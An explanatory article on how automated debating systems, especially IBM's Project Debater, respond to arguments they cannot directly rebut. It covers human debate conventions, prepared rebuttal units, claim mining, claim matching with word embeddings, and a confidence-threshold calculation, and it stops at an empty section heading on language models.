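# What AI debate systems do when they cannot directly rebut an opponent

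## What a debater can do with an argument it cannot answer

An automated debater is a program that argues for one side of a question against an opponent, who may be a person or another program. Many of these systems borrow the form of competitive debating. Two sides receive a motion, such as that a city should close its centre to cars, and someone other than the debaters assigns one side to defend it and the other to oppose it. Each debater argues for its assigned side regardless of what it would otherwise judge true. The two sides speak in turn, and then a judge, which can be a person, an audience or another model, decides which side is right or has won.

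Researchers have built automated debaters in three main ways. Modular debaters divide the work among separate components (one transcribes speech, another finds arguments, another picks a reply) and speak largely from retrieved text. IBM's Project Debater is the best-known example. Rule-based dialogue systems store arguments in a formal structure and follow explicit rules about which moves can follow which. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write new speeches once a user tells them which side to defend. Some researchers hope to use debates between language models to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check on their own.

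Any automated debater will eventually face an argument it has no good reply to. Human debaters know this problem well, and their handbooks describe most of the ways to handle it.

### The possible responses

In an invented debate on closing the city centre to cars, the opponent of the motion argues that many customers drive to the shops and will stay away if they cannot, that the shops will therefore lose customers, and that the council should leave the streets open.

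The simplest response is to deny the claim: "Shops will gain customers, because people stay longer in streets without traffic." The debater could also dispute the premise and say that most shoppers come by bus. Or it could challenge the inference from the premise to the claim, without disputing either: "Customers drive today because they can park at the door. That does not mean they would stay away if they had to walk for five minutes."

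The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains this difference using the standard terms, which come from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opponent's conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the opponent's premises support the conclusion in the case at hand, though the conclusion may still be true. The prediction that shops will gain customers is a rebutting defeater, and the remark about parking at the door is an undercutting one.

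*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) builds the distinction into a framework for specifying formal systems of argument and illustrates it with an example. A jogger sees John in Holland Park, in London, but Jan reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time that morning. Jan's report rebuts the belief that John was in the park. Then John becomes a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and Jan turns out to be his friend, so Jan has a reason to lie. This undercuts Jan's report by removing the support that a witness's word would normally give to the claim that John was in Amsterdam, but it is not evidence that he was in London.

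Undercutting works only where the step from premise to conclusion allows exceptions. Nobody can undercut the step from "John was in Holland Park" to "John was in London", because the first guarantees the second, so an opponent has to attack the premise. Most arguments about public policy do allow exceptions, so a debater can usually look for an undercutting reply as well as a rebutting one. A debater can rebut "shops will lose customers" by recognizing the claim and knowing something against it, but undercutting it also requires following how the opponent reached it.

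A direct rebuttal gives a reason against the specific claim or inference the opponent made, so rebutting and undercutting replies both qualify. A debater that can find neither can use only the remaining responses.

One option is to concede the point and argue that something else outweighs it, as in "Even if some shops lose customers, fewer children will grow up breathing exhaust fumes, and that matters more." A concession openly grants the opponent's point, whether or not the debater adds that something else outweighs it. *Other Common Rebuttal Strategies*, a guide from the Philomathean Society, the debating society of the American school Phillips Academy, recommends the move for an argument that a speaker cannot directly rebut, provided the argument is not a major one for the speaker's overall case. A debater who has argued for closure on public health grounds can grant the loss of customers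 with little damage to the case. If the debater had argued that closure would revive local business, the same concession would give up most of the case.

Teaching slides from St Leonard's College (2022) divide outweighing into two steps. The speaker first explains why the opponent's point, even if true, does less harm or good than the opponent claims, and then compares what is left with the speaker's own material. In the example, the debater might argue that the loss will fall mainly on shops selling bulky goods, and then set that smaller loss against the gain in health. The Philomathean Society's *Impact Calculus* lists five measures for the comparison: probability, magnitude, scope, time frame and reversibility. On reversibility, the debater might add that damage to a child's lungs may be permanent, whereas a shop can win its customers back. A training handout, *Constructing an Argument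 and Avenues of Rebuttal* (2026), lists the possible replies in the order a debater would fall back on them: the point is untrue; it is true but unimportant; it is true and important, but something else outweighs it.

The debater can also answer with a general principle, such as "A city must never trade its residents' health for revenue." The Philomathean Society gives the example of a speaker who defends the death penalty because it saves the state money, and an opponent who replies that the state must preserve life and that life is always worth more than money. The guide expects the opponent to then explain why the principle should outweigh the particular gain. Without such an explanation, the reply about residents' health would fit almost any economic objection to almost any public health measure. It is a weak answer, but a system can use it with only a rough idea of what the opponent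 argued. A general principle can thus serve as a fallback response, which is what a system says when it has no specific reply it trusts. The system can also fall back on presenting more of its own case.

It is easier still to raise a new argument, such as "Closing the centre will also let ambulances through faster." If the debater was supposed to answer the point about the shops, this is a shift of argument, because it leaves that point unanswered. The difference between a shift and an outweighing reply is smaller than it looks. If the debater had added that faster ambulances matter more than the shops' takings, the judge could have weighed one against the other, and the same sentence would have been part of an outweighing reply.

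Human debaters define "rebuttal" broadly enough to include such comparisons. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) counts as rebuttal any material that shows the other side's arguments to be wrong, irrelevant, comparatively unimportant or otherwise inferior. Speakers need not label it, and material that builds their own case can also count. By that standard, conceding the claim about customers and outweighing it is a full reply, even though it does not rebut the claim directly.

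Finally, the debater can say nothing about the shops. An opponent's point that the debater never answers is called a dropped argument.

### Why a direct rebuttal may be missing

Which of these responses is sensible depends on why the direct rebuttal is missing, and there are three quite different reasons.

The system may have failed to recognise the point, either because the opponent made it indirectly or because the transcription was poor. For example, instead of saying that shops would lose customers, the opponent might tell a story about an aunt whose bakery depends on people who stop on the way home from work. A listener would infer the general claim at once, but a program that looks for statements about retail trade might miss it. The system cannot sensibly concede a point it has not identified, because it could grant something the opponent never asked for. Replying from principle or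 returning to its own case is less risky. Human debaters can also ask for clarification. In the World Universities format, a debater may offer a speaker on the other side a "point of information", an interjection of up to 15 seconds that can be a question, and the speaker may accept or refuse it.

The system may instead have recognised the point, such as the opponent's claim that shops will lose customers, but found no reply in its stored material or through its own reasoning. "Even if" suits this case because it grants the point for the sake of argument without committing the debater to a view on whether it is true. The debater may also be able to undercut the claim, since showing that the opponent has not established it can take less evidence than showing that it is false. Introducing a new argument is also defensible if the debater admits to leaving the shops aside and explains why.

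The remaining possibility is that the point is correct. If the shops really would lose customers, any denial would be false, and a clever one would mislead the judge. The honest response is to concede outright, "that is right, some shops will lose trade", and then argue for closing the streets anyway. The debater can also still dispute the opponent's inference that the streets should therefore stay open, since a policy can have a real drawback and still be worthwhile. But some correct points are decisive, and against those none of the responses is both honest and effective. A person in conversation could change their mind at this stage, but a debater with an assigned side could do so only by giving up the debate.

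Debaters and audiences often find it hard to tell a correct argument from one they merely cannot answer. A program that searches its stored counter-arguments and finds none gets the same result in both cases. People face a similar problem when an argument seems wrong to them but they cannot find the flaw.

### Dropped arguments and concessions in human debate

Competitive debating has no single rule for arguments that go unanswered. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for an American tournament, has the strictest convention. Judges treat a dropped argument as true even if they personally disagree with it, and a debater who misses the first opportunity to answer it may not do so later. The penalty is limited to that argument, so a side can lose it and still win the debate. The side that made the argument must also repeat it in every later speech, because judges disregard anything missing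 from the final speeches.

This convention keeps judges from putting their own opinions in place of the debaters'. But it rewards quantity, because a side can make more arguments than anyone could answer in the time and then claim the unanswered ones. The guide partly guards against this by requiring teams to show that the arguments they are winning outweigh those the other side may be winning.

Judges at the World Universities Debating Championships have more discretion. They credit an argument unless the other side successfully rebuts it or it is wildly implausible or contradictory, and they then weigh the unanswered argument against everything else in the debate. The argument still counts if later speakers move on to other matters. A team may skip a claim that is both seriously implausible and marginal to the opponent's speech, but it cannot count on the judges to refute the claim for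 it. According to the championships' manual, teams that thought they had done well but ranked low often ignored key arguments or failed to hear them.

The World Schools Debating Championship departs further from the American rule. In *Notes for Adjudicators*, Erskine, Dixon and colleagues (1995) tell its judges to assess an argument's strength whether or not the other team rebuts it, so a weak argument earns few marks even if it goes unanswered. They add that a team that lets a plainly weak major argument pass may have committed a greater fault than the team that made it.

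Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)* also finds that the effect of not responding to an argument depends on the format. In Public Forum, judges generally treat a failure to respond as agreement. In World Schools, British Parliamentary (the format of the university championships) and the Canadian national format, judges do not always do this, and the team that made the argument has to explain repeatedly why it matters. Vancouver Debate calls any failure to respond a concession, as debaters commonly do, but the term then covers both conceding aloud and staying silent. Both may leave the judge with the same unanswered claim, but only a speaker who concedes aloud gets to explain why the claim should not decide the debate. *Collapsing Is Only Scary If You're a Building*, from the coaching company Ethos Debate, recommends conceding openly for this reason and suggests that it also protects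 the speaker's credibility.

None of these conventions requires a debater to answer everything, and there would not be time to. University championship speeches last seven minutes. As a rough guide for three-speaker teams, St Leonard's College suggests that the first speaker against the motion spend about 25 per cent of the speech on rebuttal, second speakers 25 to 35 per cent and third speakers 80 to 90 per cent. A speaker who spends 25 per cent of an eight-minute speech on rebuttal has two minutes to answer everything the other side has said so far.

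Choosing which arguments to answer is therefore part of the skill, and judges mark it. Erskine and colleagues count the quality of a rebuttal towards content and the choice of what to rebut towards strategy. A speaker who answers the critical issues badly should score poorly on content but reasonably on strategy, while one who answers trivial points and leaves crucial arguments unanswered should lose marks for strategy. They also point out that one reply can answer many examples. If an opponent of car-free streets brings up a bakery, a florist and a bookshop, one good argument about retail trade in general answers all three, so the debater does not need to discuss each shop.

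A debater who cannot answer an argument has fewer options late in a debate. The last speakers in a university championship debate must not add new arguments, and *Rebuttal Speeches*, from the American league NCFCA, likewise reserves rebuttal speeches for responding to and extending existing lines of argument. Switching to a new argument at that point breaks the rules, whereas in the first speech it would only have been evasive.

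Preparation relieves some of the pressure. The Law Society of Scotland's *Rebuttal* advises teams to anticipate the other side's case and prepare replies to the obvious points, while staying flexible. A team proposing to close a city centre to cars can be almost certain that its opponents will raise the effect on shops, so it can bring figures on retail trade.

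## How Project Debater prepares replies before it hears its opponent

IBM's Project Debater prepares replies much more extensively than a human team would. Before it processes any of the opponent's speech, it gathers claims the opponent might make and material for answering them.

IBM began building Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a human champion on stage. The system took part in two debates before a small audience in June 2018. It officially debuted on 11 February 2019, arguing for subsidizing preschool against Harish Natarajan, a 2016 grand finalist at the World Universities Debating Championships. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, describes the complete system.

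The debates follow a simplified version of the parliamentary style that university debaters use. Once the organisers announce the motion, each side has 15 minutes to prepare. The sides then alternate, each giving two speeches of up to four minutes each, an opening speech and a second speech, and then a closing statement of up to two minutes. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. Project Debater speaks first, so it has to answer its human opponent's opening speech in its own second speech, where it also presents further arguments.

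Speeches of that length are hard for a program to follow. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Bar-Haim, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts them with the input to conversational agents, which only have to understand a single short command. A debater may spread one idea over several non-consecutive sentences, or merely allude to it.

Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that one model could do everything a debate requires, so they divided the work among four modules. The argument mining module searches newspaper articles for arguments about the motion. The argument knowledge base supplies arguments that recur across many motions, most of them written by hand. The rebuttal module checks which predicted claims the opponent made and proposes replies. The debate construction module then chooses from this material and arranges it into speeches. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy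 debating system* (2025) describes a later system for policy debate that still splits the work among specialist agents, including one for rebuttal, but runs those agents on a language model.

### The rebuttal unit

Slonim and colleagues use the term "lead" for a claim that the opponent might make. For each lead, Project Debater keeps a rebuttal unit, which contains something to listen for and something to say in reply. *Advances in Debating Technologies*, a set of tutorial slides (Slonim, 2021), illustrates a rebuttal unit with a motion to increase the use of telemedicine.

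The unit consists of three short texts. The first is the claim the system listens for, "degraded care". That phrase would make little sense read aloud, so the second is a full sentence for referring to the claim: the care offered by telemedicine is not as good as traditional care. The third is the reply that comparative studies have found no correlation between telemedicine and patients' prognosis.

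After the opponent's speech, the system checks the transcript for each claim on its list, chooses which of the matching units to use, and speaks the restated claim followed by the reply. The slides give a sample from a debate on the Paris climate agreement, in which the system says that its opponent, John Smith, claimed the agreement has failed. The system grants that there are flaws in how the agreement works in practice, but says that these are not essential to the agreement's mission and that changes in organisation and leadership would be a better remedy.

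*Towards Effective Rebuttal* (Lavee, Orbach and colleagues, 2019) explains why the system does not quote its opponent directly. Spontaneous speech contains repetitions and broken-off sentences, and automatic transcription adds errors of its own. In the paper's recordings, the error rate was about 7 per cent, or roughly fifty errors in a typical speech. A single error would make a quotation unusable, whereas a claim taken from a newspaper or written by a person is usually free of these problems.

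Preparing the units also makes every possible response available in advance, so people can at least check the hand-written ones. But prepared replies work better against a claim itself than against the opponent's reasons for it. The studies of patients' prognosis count against the claim of worse care, whatever the opponent's reasons. A prepared reply can undercut the claim only if its author guessed both the claim and those reasons.

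### Finding leads and replies for a new motion

The system has to assemble its units for motions it has never encountered. It draws its leads from news articles, an online debate database and the argument knowledge base, and finds the replies differently for each source.

The news collection contains about 400 million articles published between 2011 and 2018. Well before any debate, the system splits them into sentences and indexes each sentence by its words and the concepts and names it mentions. When it receives a motion, it retrieves sentences likely to contain relevant arguments, ranks them with neural models and predicts which side each one supports. It uses the arguments for its own side in its speeches, and the claims for the other side become leads.

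Lavee and colleagues describe how Project Debater mines texts for claims its opponent might make. One component cuts the exact claim out of the surrounding sentence, and filters then remove claims that are unlikely to produce a good match. The filters discard claims of more than ten words, because these may contain more than one idea. They also discard claims that name a person, place or organisation other than the topic itself, because these are too specific, and claims with an unexplained "this" or "that". In a test on 200 motions, 86 per cent of the mined texts were valid claims that the system had assigned to the correct side. The mining found candidate claims for 93.5 per cent of the motions, while an earlier collection of arguments from the debate database covered 39 per cent.

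To answer a lead from the news, the system looks for evidence, meaning a sentence that indicates whether a claim is true and does more than assert a belief. It picks evidence that mentions similar concepts and that it predicts will oppose the opponent's side. In Slonim's example, the opponent claims that telemedicine is unpleasant for patients and doctors. The system replies that a mental health chief at a Canadian health service has called it a positive experience for patients, families and staff. This reply rebuts the claim directly, but not all evidence that meets the two conditions would. A sentence about how much money telemedicine saves patients might meet them without addressing whether telemedicine is unpleasant.

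The debate database, iDebate, avoids this problem because its editors have paired each argument with a counter-argument. If the motion or a close variant appears there, the system can take the lead and the reply from the same entry. Its coverage is limited, however. Mirkin, Moshkowich and colleagues (2018), in *Listening Comprehension over Argumentative Content*, counted 684 motions on the site in January 2018, and Lavee and colleagues note that an entry typically has only three or four arguments per side.

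IBM uses an argument knowledge base to cover motions that nobody has written about in advance. Human debaters who know little about a topic often reuse arguments from earlier debates. Someone who opposes a ban, for example, can often argue that it will create a black market, whether the motion concerns alcohol or organ sales. Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019) drew on this habit in *Argument Invention from First Principles* to compile a list of recurring themes.

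Project Debater represents a motion as an action and a topic, such as "ban" and "smoking". A theme links a set of arguments to a set of motions, chosen so that a debater could plausibly use any of the arguments on any of the motions. To keep things simple, each theme has two opposing claims. In the black market theme, one claim is that prohibition makes products less available and therefore less harmful, and the other is that prohibition only increases demand.

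Two annotators drafted roughly 60 themes from an initial list of 100 motions, and the researchers cut the list of themes to 37. Of 589 further motions that the annotators had not seen when they drafted the themes, 85 per cent belonged to at least one theme. However, some themes are very broad. Nearly a third of all the motions belong to the theme on whether to keep the current system or try something new.

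Bilu and colleagues mostly chose pairs of claims that people tend to accept but weigh differently. Most people would agree, for example, that the world needs clean energy to fight climate change and that ecological measures strain the economy. Denying a claim that the audience already accepts is unlikely to work, so the natural response is to concede it and argue that something else matters more. The black market unit in Slonim's slides contains roughly this kind of reply, a concession that there may be some truth in the opponent's claim, followed by the statement that this should not stop people from doing what is right. IBM calls the reply a rebuttal, although it combines a partial concession with a general principle and would fit almost any objection.

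The system also has to decide which themes suit a new motion, and similar wording can mislead it. The black market argument is relevant to legalizing cannabis but much less so to legalizing polygamy. Bilu and colleagues combined the scores of several classifiers and discarded any theme that scored below a threshold, which they set so that half of the motions received a prediction. For those motions, the top-scoring theme was correct 86 per cent of the time. Without the three most general themes, this fell to 75 per cent.

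Mistakes at this stage affect more than a single reply. In one debate that Slonim and colleagues analysed, the system chose unsuitable themes and filled its speeches with entirely off-topic material.

The knowledge base also contains cruder replies, prepared for certain emotive words that are common in debates, such as "harmful". The system can use one to answer an argument that centres on such a word, without matching a full claim.

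Some predictions are safe enough to use before the opponent has spoken. In a sample opening speech on telemedicine, the system tells the audience that the other side will probably worry about the reliability of new technologies, and urges people not to be afraid of change.

### Replies written without knowing the topic

Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019), in *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, tested how well a reply can work when its writer does not know the debate topic. They asked an experienced competitive debater to list claims that come up in debates on many topics and write a reply to each. They did not show her the motions they would use in the test.

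She wrote 39 pairs, which the researchers then edited. They cut passages that assumed something about the rest of the speech, such as a claim to have already proven a method effective. Where a debater could also make the opposite claim, they added that claim and a reply to it, bringing the total to 55 pairs. Some of the texts have slots for the action and the topic, so "[ACTION] [TOPIC] is good for the economy" could become "subsidizing preschool is good for the economy".

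The reply to that claim is that the economy matters but cannot be the only consideration, and that in this case the harms outweigh any economic benefits. It does not include specific harms, because its author could not have known them. A judge who wanted to compare the harms with the benefits would have to find the harms elsewhere in the speech.

To check whether the claims suited the topics, the researchers first paired each of the 55 claims with each of 50 motions and asked annotators whether the claim supported the motion, opposed it or was irrelevant. The annotators judged 46 per cent of the 2,750 pairs relevant, or about 25 claims per motion. More than half of the claims were relevant to at least 20 motions. A few, such as the claim that a proposal will harm others, were general enough for any motion, while "Animals have rights" was relevant to only three.

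The next test checked whether debaters make the claims that are relevant to a motion, using 200 speeches that Mirkin and colleagues had recorded with experienced debaters. Annotators listened to each speech or read a transcript, and marked which of the relevant claims the speaker had made, explicitly or implicitly. They found at least one general-purpose claim in every speech. Mirkin and colleagues had found at least one topic-specific claim from iDebate in 86.5 per cent of the same speeches. Lavee and colleagues ran a similar test of mined news claims on a different set of 400 speeches.

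| Type of claim | Study | Candidates per speech | Claims found per speech | Share of candidates found | Speeches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDebate | Mirkin and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.8 | 40% | 86.5% |
| Mined from news | Lavee and colleagues | 12.2 | 4.2 | 35% | 87.3% |
| General-purpose | Orbach and colleagues | 16.2 | 6.7 | 41% | 100% |

A general-purpose claim was about as likely to appear in a speech as one written for the topic. The general-purpose collection had a match in every speech because it offered nearly four times as many candidates. Most matches were implicit. Speakers stated only 7 per cent of the candidate claims outright and implied another 34 per cent. Broad claims about harm are easy to find in a speech against a policy, so a match in every speech means only that the system could always find something to answer, which may not be important to the opponent's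 case. These figures come from human annotators, and a program would miss some of the claims they found.

Finally, Orbach and colleagues tested the replies on 103 speech-reply pairs. Ten annotators per pair judged whether the speaker had made the claim being answered and, if so, whether the reply was a plausible response in the context of the speech. In 87 per cent of cases, the majority found the reply plausible. This is encouraging for replies written without any knowledge of the topic, but plausibility is a modest standard, since a plausible reply may not persuade anyone. The test also used only claims that annotators had already found in the speeches, so the figure excludes errors a program would make by answering claims nobody had made.

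One failure came from a debate on goal-line technology, which detects whether a football has crossed the goal line. The opponent claimed that introducing it would lead to greater problems in the future. The prepared reply was that governments have an obligation to their citizens now, and that a society that is better off today will have more resources for improving the future. Whoever wrote the reply had evidently imagined a debate about public policy, in which a government weighs present benefits against later problems. The claim matched the opponent's speech, but the reply was absurd because goal-line technology is a matter for football authorities and does little for a society's prosperity.

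Orbach and colleagues examined the replies that annotators had unanimously rejected and found that these replies did not fit the topic, regardless of what the speaker had said. They therefore suggest first checking whether a reply suits the motion, which a system could do during its preparation time. Slonim gives a similar example of a template for arguing that people enjoy something, so society should try to fix it rather than eliminate it. This works for gambling but is grotesque for assisted suicide.

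Project Debater's version used the same idea with a more elaborate system of themes. Orbach and colleagues describe this version as a key element of the rebuttal mechanism in the debate with Natarajan. The system considers a theme's rebuttal units only if the theme matches the motion. This provides some of the screening.

### What the system leaves unanswered

Any collection of claims prepared in advance will miss many that an opponent makes, so Orbach and colleagues built theirs to rebut only some arguments. Project Debater can reply only to points it predicted, whereas a human debater who is short of time can still choose from everything the opponent said.

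The way Project Debater collects leads also makes some points much easier to predict than others. Suppose an opponent of closing a city centre to cars argues that the council promised market traders last spring that they could keep their vans beside their stalls. This might be the strongest point in the speech, but the promise is unlikely to appear in a national news archive, and the filters would remove a claim that named the market. The general themes would not include it either. The system might instead detect a broader claim about harm to the economy and answer that without mentioning the promise.

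Project Debater may leave even a predicted point unanswered. Slonim and colleagues set strict confidence thresholds for high precision, meaning that most of what the system accepts should be correct, but it also discards much relevant material as a result. In one evaluation, it produced an average of 1,496 words per debate on the motions where it performed best and only 793 on those where it performed worst. Across another set of 78 motions, replies made up 11.3 per cent of its words and restatements of the opponent's claims another 2.4 per cent, though these figures include opening speeches, when there was nothing yet to answer.

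The system also cannot measure how much it has missed, because it checks its own list of leads against the speech and never lists the arguments the opponent made. If the promise to the traders matches no lead, the system has no record that the opponent raised it.

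## How a system estimates whether it has understood a point

Project Debater treats understanding an opponent as a series of yes-or-no questions. For each claim in its list of leads, it estimates whether the opponent made that claim, explicitly or by implication. This step, called claim matching, produces a score, and the system replies to the claim only if the score passes a confidence threshold.

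### From a recording to a score

Lavee and colleagues describe the steps for claims mined from the news. Speech recognition first turns the recording into text. Because full stops are not spoken, another program divides the transcript into sentences, about 29 in a typical speech. The system then compares each sentence with the claim.

Suppose the claim is "shops will lose customers" and the opponent says "stores in the centre will see fewer buyers". They share almost no words, so a keyword search would miss the connection. Lavee and colleagues use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "shops" and "stores", get similar lists. The system drops very common words like "the" and averages the lists for the rest, giving more weight to rarer words. This turns the claim and each sentence into a single list of 200 numbers. The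 system calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores any sentence whose similarity to the claim is below a fixed threshold.

The system compares each remaining sentence with the claim in three more ways. The first counts how many of the claim's Wikipedia concepts also appear in the sentence. The second looks for pairs of grammatically linked words that resemble pairs in the claim, and the third compares how strongly the two texts relate to a large set of Wikipedia concepts. The system combines the results in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if any of its parts is low. The speech's score is the average score of its best one, three or five sentences.

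A matcher's precision is the share of its reported matches that are correct, and its recall is the share of true matches that it reports. If an opponent makes four of the claims on the list, and the system reports three matches, two of them correct, its precision is 67 per cent and its recall is 50 per cent. Raising the threshold for reporting a match usually improves precision and lowers recall.

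Lavee and colleagues tested their matchers on 400 speeches by nine expert debaters, two against each of 200 motions. They also trained two more elaborate methods on labelled examples, a neural network and a combination of 23 similarity measures. They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a claim the speaker made will score higher than one the speaker did not make. Random guessing yields 0.5. Neither trained method got above 0.57. The simple formula reached just over 0.62, which means it would still put the wrong claim first in more than a third of such comparisons.

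Averaging words discards their order, so "voters punish politicians" and "politicians punish voters" produce the same list of numbers. If the system also drops "not" as a common word, as many such programs do, a claim and its denial can look identical at this step. The grammatical comparison recovers some of this information, but it works on one sentence at a time.

### Claims that nobody states outright

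The larger difficulty is that debaters rarely state the listed claims explicitly. The system had to look for an average of 12.2 mined claims per speech. A majority of annotators found 34.7 per cent of these claims in the speeches, but only 5.6 per cent were stated explicitly. That is fewer than one per speech, so a system that recognised only explicit claims would often have nothing to answer.

One of the claims was that compulsory voting is undemocratic. A speaker who says "it is undemocratic to force everyone to vote" makes the claim explicitly, and even a crude matcher should detect it. Another speaker argued that people have a right not to vote, and that if there is any reason someone might not want to vote, the state should not penalise them for staying at home. The annotators counted this as an implicit mention. The word "undemocratic" does not appear, and the argument runs over several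 sentences. A listener has to combine the right to abstain with the objection to penalties and recognise that together they amount to a complaint about democracy. Lavee and colleagues' matcher cannot do this, because it scores each sentence separately, and averaging the best three or five scores does not combine the sentences' meanings.

A listener could also read too much into the point. The speaker defended a right, and might accept that countries with compulsory voting are democratic. If the system replied that many healthy democracies make people vote, the speaker could fairly answer that they never said those countries weren't democracies.

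To limit this sort of overreach, the annotators' guidelines allow an implicit claim only if it generalises something the speaker said, summarises an argument the speaker made, or follows from one. In one example, a speaker says that adding fluoride to water is very cheap, has no proven side effects and has passed many tests. The claim that it has no side effects is explicit, and the claim that it is safe and effective is implicit because it sums up the passage. The claim that most people would not get regular fluoride treatment at the dentist is absent, although it would support the same side of the debate. The guidelines also rule out claims that need an additional logical step. For example, saying that international aid has problems but is still valuable does not count as saying that someone should fix the problems.

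Even with these rules, people often disagree about whether a speaker made a claim. Lavee and colleagues at first asked annotators only whether a speaker had mentioned a claim, and the annotators disagreed about claims the speaker had only alluded to. After the researchers separated explicit from implicit mentions and added examples, agreement on whether a claim was mentioned at all reached 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Orbach and colleagues measured 0.37 on a similar task with general-purpose claims. The answers researchers use to score a matcher therefore often reflect how most annotators interpreted the speaker.

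Orbach and colleagues observe that a speaker may imply a claim through the general position of the speech, without any single sentence containing it. When a sentence does imply the claim, the connection may depend on the sentences around it. In a debate on ending cheerleading, one speaker said that the only clear moral system is one that values individual preference. This implies that ending cheerleading would limit personal choice, but only to someone who knows that the speaker is discussing the choice to be a cheerleader. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites earlier work which found that words such as "because" and "therefore" can mislead a system looking for unstated reasoning as often as they guide it.

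*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reviews research on enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Speakers leave out what the audience already accepts, because repeating it would waste time. They also tend to leave weak reasons unstated, and readers who work out a missing statement for themselves may believe it more readily. The premise an opponent leaves out may be the one most open to attack, and a debate system that processes only explicit statements will miss it.

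### High scores without comprehension

Orbach and colleagues found that a system could do well at matching their general-purpose claims, which recur across many motions, without reading the speech. For each claim, they calculated a prior, which is how often annotators had found the claim in earlier speeches where it was a candidate. A claim found in 40 of 50 such speeches would have a prior of 0.8. They used this number as the claim's score in any new speech.

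The comparison used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, calculated at the threshold where the two are equal. The prior alone scored 0.78, while a matcher that used state-of-the-art sentence embeddings to read the speeches scored 0.64. Picking claims at random would have scored about 0.41, because that was the share of candidates that speakers had mentioned. The embeddings therefore captured some information from the speeches, but it was less useful than knowing what debaters usually say. Even BERT, a neural language model that clearly beat the older word embeddings, could not match the prior.

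The comparison was slightly unfair to BERT, because the researchers trained it only on sentences and explicit claims but calculated the prior from all the claims annotators had found in whole speeches. All the methods also had help that a real system would not have, because people had already marked which claims were relevant to the motion and which side they supported.

The prior's best predictions show that a good score requires little analysis of the opponent's speech. Among the top 20 per cent, precision was 83 per cent and recall 40 per cent, but the same five claims made up 77 per cent of those predictions. A system that relied on them would usually be right that its opponent had made a similar point, but it would give almost the same rebuttal in debate after debate.

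One way to expose such a system is to give it two speeches against the same motion and see whether its scores change. The prior would give both speeches the same scores, while Lavee and colleagues' matcher would at least produce different ones, even if many were wrong.

The prior is still useful if the system combines it with what it hears. Suppose a sentence is twice as likely to occur in a speech that makes a certain claim as in one that does not. If debaters make the claim in 80 per cent of speeches, hearing the sentence doubles the odds that this speaker has made it, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, which is a probability of about 89 per cent. If debaters make it in only 5 per cent of speeches, the same sentence raises the probability to less than 10 per cent. A rare claim therefore needs much stronger evidence, and an opponent's most original arguments are the rarest.

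Even when a system correctly matches a speech to a claim based on the speech itself, it may understand the speech only shallowly. One speaker might call compulsory voting undemocratic because people have a right to abstain, and another because reluctant voters will choose at random. Both speeches match the same claim, and the score does not show which reason the speaker gave.

### When a match is worth acting on

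Whatever method it uses to estimate whether it has understood a point, the system has to decide how sure it must be before it rebuts. Let p be the probability that the opponent made the claim. A rebuttal gains G if the opponent did make it and loses L if not, because the reply wastes time and makes the system look as if it wasn't listening. If the system doesn't rebut, it can use the time for something else worth V, such as presenting more of its own case.

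On average, a rebuttal is then worth pG − (1 − p)L. It is the better choice when this exceeds V, which rearranges to:

**p > (V + L) / (G + L)**

With invented values of 3 for G, 5 for L and 1 for V, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. The system should therefore rebut only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the opponent made the claim. The table shows what happens when L or V changes.

| Situation | G | L | V | Rebut if p exceeds |
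|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A mistaken rebuttal does little harm | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A mistaken rebuttal does great harm | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| The system has nothing else useful to say | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| The system has strong material of its own | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |

If V reaches 3, the same as G, the rebuttal is not the better choice even when the system is certain it has understood the point. Project Debater's strict thresholds, which favour precision over recall, amount to treating L as large. That seems reasonable for a system debating in front of an audience, because one reply to an argument its opponent never made could convince listeners that it understands nothing.

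The threshold also depends on the rules of the debate. Under the strict American convention, a judge treats a dropped argument as true. Suppose the system loses 4 by leaving a real argument unanswered. It loses this only if the opponent actually made the argument, so the effect is the same as adding 4 to G. With the other values unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 6/12, or 0.5. A debater in that format should answer many points that it is only fairly sure it heard.

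The formula also helps with very common claims. A claim with a prior of 0.8 passes a threshold of 0.75 before the opponent speaks, but rebutting such a general claim may do little damage to the opponent's case. If the rebuttal gains only 2 instead of 3, the threshold rises to about 0.86, and the system needs some evidence from the speech before it answers. If a designer gives every rebuttal the same value of G, the system will keep attacking the same few common claims.

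The threshold works only if p is a real probability, so the scores must be calibrated. Of all the matches to which the system assigns 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. A cosine similarity of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that the opponent made the claim.

Suppose instead that only 60 per cent of matches with a score of 0.8 are correct. The system still rebuts, because 0.8 is above the 0.75 threshold, but its average return is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5, or −0.2. It would have got 1 by talking about something else. Too little confidence also lowers the return. If 90 per cent of matches with a score of 0.6 are correct, the system gets 1 by not rebutting, when rebutting would have returned 2.2 on average.

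Researchers can correct this if the system ranks claims in the right order, but not if its ranking is close to random. They can take labelled speeches, find the score at which about 75 per cent of matches are correct, and set the threshold there. Overall precision is the wrong guide for setting the threshold because it averages near-certain matches with doubtful ones. A system with 83 per cent precision may still accept some matches that are no more likely to be right than wrong.

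Good calibration does not guarantee comprehension either. If a claim appears in 80 per cent of speeches, the prior gives it a probability of 0.8 for every speech. This is well calibrated over many debates, but it does not distinguish the speeches that make the claim from those that do not.

### What language models have changed

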